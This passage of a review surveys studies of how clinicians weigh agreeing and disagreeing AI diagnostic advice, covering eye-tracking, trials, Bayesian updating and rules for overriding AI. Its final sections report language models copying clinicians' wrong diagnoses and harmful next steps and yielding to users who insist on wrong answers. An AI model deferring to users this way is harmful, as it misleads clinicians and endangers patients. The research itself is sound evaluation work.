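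| Average fixations per case | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI's answer with explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI, as the surprise account predicts. Chanda and colleagues also found this gap in both groups when they analysed the webcam and eye-tracker data separately, although it was proportionally smaller with the eye-tracker, which is more precise.

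The counts cover the whole case, though, and most of the gap between agreement and disagreement has little to do with explanations. Dermatologists made 5.4 more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed if there was no explanation, and 6.0 more if there was one. The explanation added 2.5 fixations to cases of agreement and 3.1 to cases of disagreement. If dermatologists mainly studied explanations that contradicted them, it should have added far more to cases of disagreement. The comparison is rough because the explained round always came second, when the dermatologists had already seen the images.

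The study also defined disagreement unusually, as a difference between the AI's answer and the dermatologist's final one. The AI's answer appeared together with the image, so the researchers had no first judgement to compare. A dermatologist who initially suspected a melanoma but accepted the AI's different answer after studying its reasons at length would count as having agreed. Hard images could also have led to both more looking and more disagreement. Chanda and colleagues found more fixations on images that divided the dermatologists, but the correlation was weak with the plain AI (0.14) and absent with the AI that gave explanations (0.01), so difficulty probably accounts for only part of the gap.

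The explanations seemed to help. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% with the plain AI to 82.7% with explanations. The study doesn't connect that gain to what individual dermatologists looked at.

Researchers can decide when a scripted AI disagrees, which removes the problem of difficult cases. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) used one in *What's the Difference?* to study self-diagnosis by laypeople. Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a reason in two or three sentences, after which the participants chose and rated their confidence again. The AI agreed with each participant in four randomly selected cases and disagreed in the other four, whatever the participant had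 chosen.

Participants changed their answer in 45.7% of cases after the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% after it agreed. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement, or 4.7 and 2.6 seconds in a statistical model that allows for the skewed times. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

Timing began only after the spoken advice had ended and the answer options had reappeared. Participants couldn't skim the advice, so the extra seconds were time spent deciding. The result supports part of the surprise account, because disagreement prompted more thought even when everyone heard the whole message. It also gives reason to doubt that the extra time in the dropout study was mostly reading.

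Participants became much more confident when the AI agreed with them, by 0.96 points on average, which gave them less reason to keep looking. When the AI disagreed, their confidence fell by only 0.09 points on average, because losses in one group were partly offset by gains in another. Participants who kept their answer lost 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one.

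The sample was young, and most of it came from the researchers' extended networks. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether the switching or the extra thought helped participants.

### Clinicians who stop at the confirming line

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, saw something closer to selective exposure. They watched 12 US clinicians think aloud while working through two difficult cases based on real patients, with a chatbot available. One patient had a severe penicillin allergy and pneumonia after a lung transplant. The other had a transplanted kidney and septic shock.

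The clinicians gave the chatbot plenty of detail about the patient in 82% of encounters but rarely read its answer in full. In 70% of encounters, they scanned it for a keyword, a number or a sign that they were on the right track. One clinician worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud and then asked about the dose of one drug, vancomycin. The answer ran to several paragraphs and included other treatments, but the clinician stopped reading once the dose appeared. The clinician described looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

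The chatbot's alternatives to the plan were on the screen, but the clinician had what they needed and moved on. People worry about this behaviour with AI second opinions. The clinician would have seen a reason to reconsider only if it had come before the dose in the chatbot's answer.

Rahdari and colleagues coded whether clinicians read an answer in full or scanned it, but not whether the skipped text supported or contradicted the clinician's plan, so the 70% does not measure how often clinicians sought confirmation. Much of the scanning was also ordinary lookup. In 86% of encounters, clinicians used the chatbot to fetch facts such as a dose, and someone who asks for a dose can reasonably stop reading once they find it.

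The way clinicians asked the question seems to have mattered. Seven of the 12 used the chatbot however they liked. For part of one case, the other five had to write a note to a specialist, as they would in a hospital, and use it as their question. These five engaged more critically with the answers. They checked whether the chatbot had identified the main problem, and one objected to the order of its recommended steps. Only five people did this, and their session was more closely guided, so it's hard to tell whether the note or the guidance made the difference. The note may have helped because a request for a specialist's opinion, unlike a request for a dose, has no obvious stopping point.

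Rahdari and colleagues also gave the clinicians a questionnaire that separates "maximizers", who search for the best option, from "satisficers", who settle for a good enough one. In this small group, maximizers tended to ask narrower questions and stop at the first confirmation, while satisficers were more willing to use the chatbot to compare options. The researchers suggest that maximizers preferred to synthesize the information themselves and wanted the chatbot only to check their synthesis.

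### Longer looking may be a search for flaws

All four studies are consistent with the idea that people stop looking once something reassures them. When the AI's headline agrees with them, they feel reassured at once and hardly read on. When they ask a chatbot a question with a plan already in mind, they stop at the first line that fits the plan. When the AI disagrees, they don't feel reassured, so they keep looking.

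If that rule is right, longer times during disagreements aren't evidence against selective exposure. Suppose the doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI suggests a clot. She goes down the list, passes over the heart rate, the calf and the oxygen level, and stops at the fever, which fits pneumonia. She has looked at every line and spent longer on the screen than she would have if the AI had agreed with her, but she spent all of that time looking for support for her first judgement.

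Older research suggests that people read opposing material to defend their own views. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, a summary of experiments and a meta-analysis, concludes that people often attend to information that opposes their attitudes, examine it carefully and remember it fairly well. Its explanation is that people can defend an attitude without avoiding information that challenges it. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose more opposing information when they thought it would be easy to refute. Chanda and colleagues likewise suggest that a dermatologist who disagrees with the AI may be "searching for inconsistencies", though they add that eye-tracking can't show why someone looked.

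But people can't be looking only for faults when the AI disagrees, because they change their minds too often. Participants gave up their first answer in over 40% of disagreements in both the dropout study and the voice study. In the dropout study, those who took longer over the final answer were somewhat more likely to switch, although the link was not statistically significant. If they had spent that time mainly looking for flaws, one would expect them to switch less often. Participants in the voice study who kept their answer still lost some confidence, so the disagreement had affected them too.

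Some people probably take longer because they are considering the AI's argument, and others because they are coming up with arguments against it. The average time doesn't distinguish between the two groups. None of the four studies tested the stopping rule directly. The chatbot sessions provide the weakest evidence for it because nobody recorded whether the AI's answer agreed with the clinician's plan.

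### When the person and the AI share an error

Reading less when the AI agrees is partly sensible. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier to compare switching rates, the person is wrong in 20% of the cases where the AI agrees with her and in 60% of those where it disagrees, so if her time is limited, it makes sense to spend more of it on each disagreement. But half of her 300 errors are in the cases where the AI agrees. A tool that shows explanations only when the AI disagrees would give her no explanation to help her catch those errors.

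Rosbach and colleagues studied shared errors among 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. This percentage matters because some genetic tests give false negatives if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The study used a real AI that was very accurate on about half of the images and unreliable on the rest. The AI showed example cells to explain its estimate.

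The researchers looked at cases in which a pathologist's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. They then estimated how much the first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one.

| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate, both wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
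| Weight of the person's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Confidence in the final estimate (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pathologists gave the AI more weight when it confirmed their mistake, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The analysis includes only wrong final answers, so it leaves out every case in which a pathologist used the AI to correct herself. And when the pathologist's initial estimate and the AI's are close together and wrong in the same direction, it's hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically.

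The extra weight by itself would also add little error. If the two estimates are at most 15 points apart, raising the AI's weight from 0.43 to 0.60 moves the final estimate by less than three points. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the pathologist's estimate is 45% and the AI's is 50%. Any compromise between them is at least 15 points too high. To get closer to the truth, she would have to re-examine the image and doubt both numbers, and her higher confidence makes that less likely.

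These results fit the shorter decision times in the dropout and voice studies, but they can't show that pathologists kept their shared errors because they stopped looking.

### What time pressure does

For half of the images, the pathologists had a ten-second countdown, and the image began to blur before time ran out, though they could still submit an estimate afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues expected the time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. They report that it weakened the bias but made the pathologists rely more on the AI.

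The first of these results may just be the second in another form. The researchers measured confirmation bias as the slope relating the final estimate's distance from the AI's to the first estimate's distance from it. The slope was 0.65 without a countdown and 0.56 with one. But anyone who always moves the same share of the way towards the AI's estimate will also produce such a slope. If a pathologist says 40%, the AI says 60% and she moves 35% of the way, she ends at 47%, with 65% of the gap remaining. If the countdown makes her move 44% of the way, 56% of the gap remains, so the slope falls even though she treats welcome and unwelcome advice alike.

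Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed habit of this kind could produce the slope, and therefore estimated separate weights for close and distant advice. They did not repeat that analysis separately with and without the countdown, so the experiment does not firmly establish whether time pressure weakens confirmation bias.

The increase in reliance is better supported. Averaged over all the images, pathologists moved 49% of the way towards the AI without a countdown and 55% with one, a statistically significant difference. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people with ten. Hurried people seem to accept more of the AI's advice. The pathology experiment doesn't show whether they also read less of its explanation, though they can't have read much in the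 ten seconds they had for the whole task.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies measures how much of the supporting and contradicting AI arguments clinicians open or read when a screen offers both. Measuring this would be the most direct test of the two predictions. Total time is not a substitute, because it doesn't show how much time clinicians spent on each side.

A study could settle this by recording a doctor's first judgement, presenting arguments of similar length for both diagnoses, and tracking her gaze or clicks on each argument separately. It would have to randomize the order of the arguments, since people tend to start at the top and may not finish. The arguments should also be about equally strong, or a doctor who spends longer on the stronger one will look biased when she isn't.

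Such a study would need many cases in which the AI agrees with the doctor but also lists points against their shared answer. If she looks at the screen for three seconds in one of those cases, the researchers could see whether she spent any of that time reading the point about the fever.

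## When contradicting evidence is seen but does not change the decision

The doctor in the invented case could read all three findings that point to a clot and still treat only pneumonia. She might be wrong, or she might have weighed the findings and had good reason to keep her first judgement.

She could also make the opposite mistake and discount evidence from the patient in favor of the AI's advice. For example, she might start blood thinners because the AI diagnosed a clot, even though the fever and yellow phlegm fit pneumonia. The two mistakes need opposite remedies, because a more forceful AI would help a doctor who dismisses good advice but harm one who follows bad advice.

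In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of its correct ones. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but this doesn't show that the people who accepted wrong recommendations doubted them.

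### Doctors who keep their own diagnosis

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer and its precursors in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus. The endoscopists saw half of the videos first without and then with an AI that marks suspicious areas with a heatmap, and the other half in the reverse order. Pathologists had established the correct diagnoses from tissue samples. The counts below cover 1,034 decisions.

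| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided diagnosis right | 640 decisions: 629 kept the right answer, 11 left it | 70 decisions: 50 kept the right answer, 20 switched to the wrong one |
| Unaided diagnosis wrong | 240 decisions: 86 switched to the right answer, 154 kept the wrong one | 84 decisions: 79 kept the wrong answer, 5 left it |

Roser and colleagues report that examiners disregarded correct advice in 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%). This understates the problem, because the examiner and the AI agreed from the start in most decisions. In the 240 decisions where the AI could have corrected an error, examiners kept the error in 154 (64%). They switched in the other 36%, compared with 29% of the decisions where the AI was wrong, so they were only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad.

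An examiner who always followed the AI would have been right in 880 of the 1,034 decisions, compared with the examiners' actual 770. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have added about 16% more correct assessments. But the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, because examiners would also have lost the 55 right answers they gave when the AI was wrong.

In interviews, examiners often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". A heatmap that stayed visible for more than three seconds accompanied 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong, so a flickering heatmap was a reason for caution. The flickering heatmap may also have been easy to miss. Nobody tracked the examiners' eyes, so some of the advice counted as disregarded may have gone unnoticed.

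Roser and colleagues also conclude that experts were more averse to the AI than non-experts, partly because experts more often abandoned a right answer that the AI supported. But this happened only 11 times in total, five of them among the study's four experts. Dropping an answer that the AI shares is also odd evidence of aversion to the AI. The examiners may have judged the same video differently on a second viewing.

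Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar reluctance in mental health care. They gave professionals and psychology students written cases along with a mock AI's advice on assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind). Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their diagnosis.

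Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would show the same pattern. Anyone who thinks a patient needs urgent care will accept a recommendation for urgent care more readily than a recommendation to put the patient on a waiting list. To demonstrate bias, a study would have to show that people dismiss contrary advice more often than its accuracy warrants.

### Clinicians who take part of the advice

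A doctor can adopt part of a treatment plan, so acceptance is harder to define than for a diagnosis. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US hospital system decide how to treat four patients with sepsis from the records of real cases. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the intravenous fluids and the drug that raises blood pressure. They judged the first patient without AI and the other three with an AI's recommendation, shown first as plain text, then with a chart of the patient data behind it, and finally with a ranking of five possible treatments.

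The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done, so the study can't show how often clinicians would reject that advice in ordinary use. Participants chose the AI's treatment in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and in 33% when they didn't. Explanations did not change how often they followed the recommendation, although participants rated the AI as more useful when it showed the data behind its advice.

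From what the clinicians said aloud, Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The AI influenced none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They often took one part and left another, but the AI had no influence on 18 of their 36 decisions |
| Consider | 3 | They followed the AI in three of nine decisions, mainly when unsure, and decided for themselves in the rest |
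| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice in all six decisions |

In total, the AI had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. But some clinicians who ignored it still lost confidence. One said the recommendation "made me question more than I would've" but gave fluids as planned. Another, in the "negotiate" group, wanted to start with fluids and add the blood-pressure drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. A log would record this as a rejection, though it is closer to a conditional acceptance.

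Some of the scepticism came from a flaw in the tool: the model had sorted past fluid doses into a few levels, most of them very small by clinical standards. One clinician compared a recommended 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

AI advice may also change clinicians' decisions without persuading them to adopt the AI's recommendation. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched the treatment that most of the senior doctors had chosen unaided. With AI, 50% did, but only six of the 36 decisions that differed from the seniors' choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and because the patient without AI always came first, practice or fatigue could also have contributed. Nobody knows which treatments were best for these patients, so the study can't show whether clinicians were right not to follow the AI.

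### Doctors who keep the AI's answer when patients contradict it

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which the AI was wrong and physicians could see the evidence against it. The researchers recruited 241 physicians online and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, analysed the answers of 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, both of which were invented. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

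The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
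| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. About 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second, because the physician treated fewer patients in the second. This difference would make the labels seem right. To notice the error, she would have to compare only the patients she treated, who recovered at the same rate in both groups. The same could happen in a hospital if an AI marks some patients as unlikely to benefit, doctors treat fewer of them, and their poorer outcomes then appear to confirm the prediction.

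The physicians may have been reasonable to keep some faith in the labels. With only 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points even if the true recovery rates were the same. For the same reason, similar recovery rates in such small groups can't rule out a real difference of that size. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that participants probably assumed someone had validated the AI, and that deferring to it may have been sensible for a disease they knew nothing about.

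The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw around 18 of them recover, the same proportion as among the treated, but still rated the drug as moderately effective. The AI may not have caused this, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group in the experiment worked without labels. The labels do explain the 20-point difference between the two ratings. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public with labels that were not attributed to an AI, so the problem may be trust in any official-looking classification.

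### Whether training protects doctors from wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested wrong advice in a more realistic task. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians had accurate recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations.

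*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the flawed cases, in which a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

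Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had been offered. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

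The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with accurate advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the three cases with erroneous advice.

But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap could come from accurate advice raising scores in one group rather than errors lowering them in the other. The trial therefore can't show whether the errors pushed physicians below their unaided level, or how far. As Bihorac points out, it also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone took the course. The scores also don't show whether a physician considered the drooping eyelids and deferred to the AI anyway, or never checked its answer against the case.

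Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues gave them a reason to doubt particular answers, which a general warning can't do, but the traffic light will stay green if the other models make the same mistake.

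### Why a more accurate AI has to disagree

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an AI can't outperform doctors if it rarely contradicts them. An AI that always gave the doctor's answer would be exactly as accurate as she is. To be more accurate, it has to give a different answer in at least some of the cases she gets wrong. Yet doctors don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. Marwaha and colleagues conclude that accurate advice isn't enough and that algorithms must also change doctors' minds when the doctors are wrong. They suggest structured procedures for how doctors and AI interact.

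In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the AI's answer can correct the doctor only in the 150 where the AI is right and she is wrong. In the 600 where both are right, it can't make her diagnosis more accurate.

An AI can also be useful when it agrees with the doctor. Agreement can spare a patient an unnecessary test, and one of the intensive-care clinicians valued the AI's suggestion of a specific dose when they already agreed on the treatment. Even an AI that gives the same wrong answer as the doctor can help her if it lists the evidence against that answer and she reads it.

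Designing a tool to change physicians' minds is also risky, because the AI has no way to detect when the physician is wrong. It can only support its own answer. In 250 of the 1,000 cases, only one of them is right, and in 100 of those the AI would be supporting the wrong answer. The text explanations in the student dropout study made some participants switch almost as often for wrong advice as for right advice. A tool therefore has to give the physician a way to tell right advice from wrong.

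### When discounting the AI is reasonable

How far the doctor should move depends on how sure she was beforehand and how well the AI separates clots from pneumonia. Suppose that the patient must have one or the other, and that testing has shown that the AI answers "clot" for 90% of patients with a clot and 15% of patients with pneumonia. Its answer is then six times as likely if the patient has a clot as if she has pneumonia. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, says:

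**odds of a clot afterwards = odds of a clot before × 6**

The table applies the rule to 1,000 patients like this one, for doctors who start with different beliefs.

| Chance of a clot before seeing the AI | Patients with a clot for whom the AI answers "clot" | Patients with pneumonia for whom it answers "clot" | Chance of a clot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 86% |
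| 20% | 180 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 60% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | about 143 of 950 | 24% |

A doctor who was 80% sure of pneumonia should now think a clot is more likely than pneumonia. The anchored doctor described earlier lowered her confidence only from 80% to 75%, which is far too little. That change would be right only for a much less accurate AI, one that answered "clot" for 90% of patients with clots and for about two-thirds of those with pneumonia.

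A doctor who was 95% sure of pneumonia can reasonably keep her diagnosis after an AI suggests a clot. Taking the AI's 90% detection rate to mean a 90% chance of a clot would be base rate neglect, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as underweighting base rates when estimating probabilities. But keeping her diagnosis doesn't justify disregarding the AI's advice. A 24% chance of a clot is far too high to ignore, so she should order the CT scan even though she still expects it to show no clot.

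The calculation also assumes that the AI's answer is new evidence. If the doctor had considered the heart rate, the swollen calf and the low oxygen level before settling on 20%, multiplying the odds by six would partly count those findings twice. If she had overlooked the calf, the AI's answer adds important information. The explanation lets her check which of the AI's reasons she has already taken into account.

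A clinician may also have information that the AI lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives the example of two patients with identical chest X-rays, only one of whom has a partly collapsed lung. A doctor who can tell which one must be using information that isn't in the X-ray, so she could improve an algorithm's predictions even if it is more accurate than she is overall. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study mentioned bedside checks that the AI couldn't perform, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

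Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) tested whether adding physicians' judgements improved predictions for 724 patients. The average error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, although using the judgements selectively might have helped more. In the sepsis study, the clinicians couldn't carry out the bedside checks they described, so wanting those checks would have justified waiting for a result but not rejecting the advice.

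Confidence alone doesn't justify keeping the original decision either. The experts in the Barrett's study were more confident than the non-experts regardless of how well they performed. A doctor who says she is 95% sure should be right about 95% of the times she says it, but few doctors have a record that would let them check this.

### Rules for handling disagreement

Doctors can't do this arithmetic for every patient, and they rarely know the AI's error rates for cases like the one in front of them. Ethicists and regulators have therefore proposed simpler rules, which Pozzi and colleagues group into three types: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another human.

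Deferring makes most sense when the AI is clearly more accurate. The Barrett's examiners would have done better by always following the AI, and the trade magazine Medical Economics describes research in which having a human check a superior AI made results worse. Some philosophers argue that a doctor who cares about the truth should adopt a superior AI's verdict, even though this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Pozzi and colleagues object that published claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that the rule gives too little weight to what a doctor learns from examining and listening to a patient. The rule also leaves the doctor responsible for a decision she may be unable to explain.

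Overruling the AI has more support among future doctors. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the 833 students who answered agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested, accurate algorithm. Laws and guidelines are more cautious. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, and the World Health Organization asks for something similar in its guidance. Pozzi and colleagues object that such provisions give doctors the power to overrule the AI without explaining when to use it. A doctor who overruled the AI in every disagreement would never be corrected by it, so in the 1,000 invented cases she would be right in 700, the same number as without it.

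Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" has a doctor consult a second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that a patient with a blood clot may need treatment before a second doctor can weigh in. The second doctor also has biases and might propose a third treatment, leaving the first with two disagreements. The rule could also become expensive, because the doctor and AI disagree in at least 250 of the 1,000 invented cases, and each disagreement would require a colleague.

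Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to ask what a disagreement with an AI is about rather than follow a standard protocol. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. The disagreement may come from different evidence, since the doctor has seen that the patient is stable and heard her worries about bleeding. It may also come from weighing the same risks differently. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which takes the AI's advice seriously without fully accepting it.

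This is more realistic than any of the three rules, but it leaves a busy doctor with much the same discretion that Pozzi and colleagues criticise in the override provisions. A compromise also works better for doses than for diagnoses, because there is no midpoint between pneumonia and a clot. In the invented case, the doctor and the AI disagree about a fact that a CT scan can settle. But the 75-year-old's doctor has to ask her how much risk of bleeding to accept, because a scan can't determine that.

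## Getting a second opinion that is independent of the first

Rules for handling disagreement only help when the AI disagrees. Suppose the doctor in the invented case types the patient's details into a chatbot, adds that she suspects pneumonia, and asks for a second opinion. If the chatbot agrees and cites the fever and phlegm as support, it may leave out the swollen calf, and no layout or reminder can draw her attention to a finding that isn't in the answer.

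### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to keep the AI's opinion independent of the doctor's by instructing their GPT-4-based tool to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. The tool then produced a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, with comments on the evidence for and against it.

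Seventy US doctors took part, 39 of them still in training and nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, with help from Google or medical databases but not from AI. They then pasted the case and their answers into the tool, read its analysis and the comparison table, and kept or revised their answers. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first could also ask for the table. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

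| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI (the first answers of the 43) | 75% |
| AI after the doctor's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the doctor's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with either order than without AI, but neither order beat the AI alone. The three-point gap between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so the result doesn't show that the orders are equally good. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up four of the 19 points, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Some of that rise may have come from taking a second look, because the trial had no comparison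 group that revised its answers without AI.

The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the doctors had typed. Everett and colleagues therefore compared 29 analyses from the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis with 29 from the group that saw the AI's analysis first, matched by case. Of the analyses the AI wrote after seeing a doctor's answers, 48% listed all three of that doctor's diagnoses. Of those it wrote without seeing a doctor's answers, 3% listed all three diagnoses of a doctor who had worked on the same case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

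The AI listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated all three of the doctor's, its list had room for only two that she had missed. This may help explain why doctors who saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They may also simply have followed a tool that was more accurate than they were.

### How a clinician's answer steers the AI

The check of 58 analyses used only two of the six cases and one model, which is now old. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. When they gave GPT-4o real doctors' answers from all six cases in the trial, the share of its lists that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

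Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, some of which reasoned at length before answering. Each version analysed each case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the case. In the second, it also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest that could delay care or harm the patient. The researchers instructed the models not to mimic the clinician.

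When given the expert's list, every version of the models included the right diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But a model could improve by copying from the list, and a doctor who already listed the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it again. The AI can therefore become more accurate but less useful as a second opinion.

With the flawed list, the models included the right diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. These losses matter most for a second opinion because seeing the clinician's list made the AI leave out a diagnosis that she had missed and that it would often have supplied.

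Models also repeated the harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each step could do. After seeing the steps that could hasten a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% of them at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. One reasoning version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, switched only 12% of the time when the clinician was right and 7% when the clinician was wrong. A hospital can't fix the problem just by buying a model that rarely changes its answer, because that model will also keep wrong diagnoses when a doctor correctly objects.

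### How often models give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, measured it in nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three rounds without adding any medical information. The models made the patient's diagnosis their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the right one. In these closer cases, the two newest models had lower rates, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

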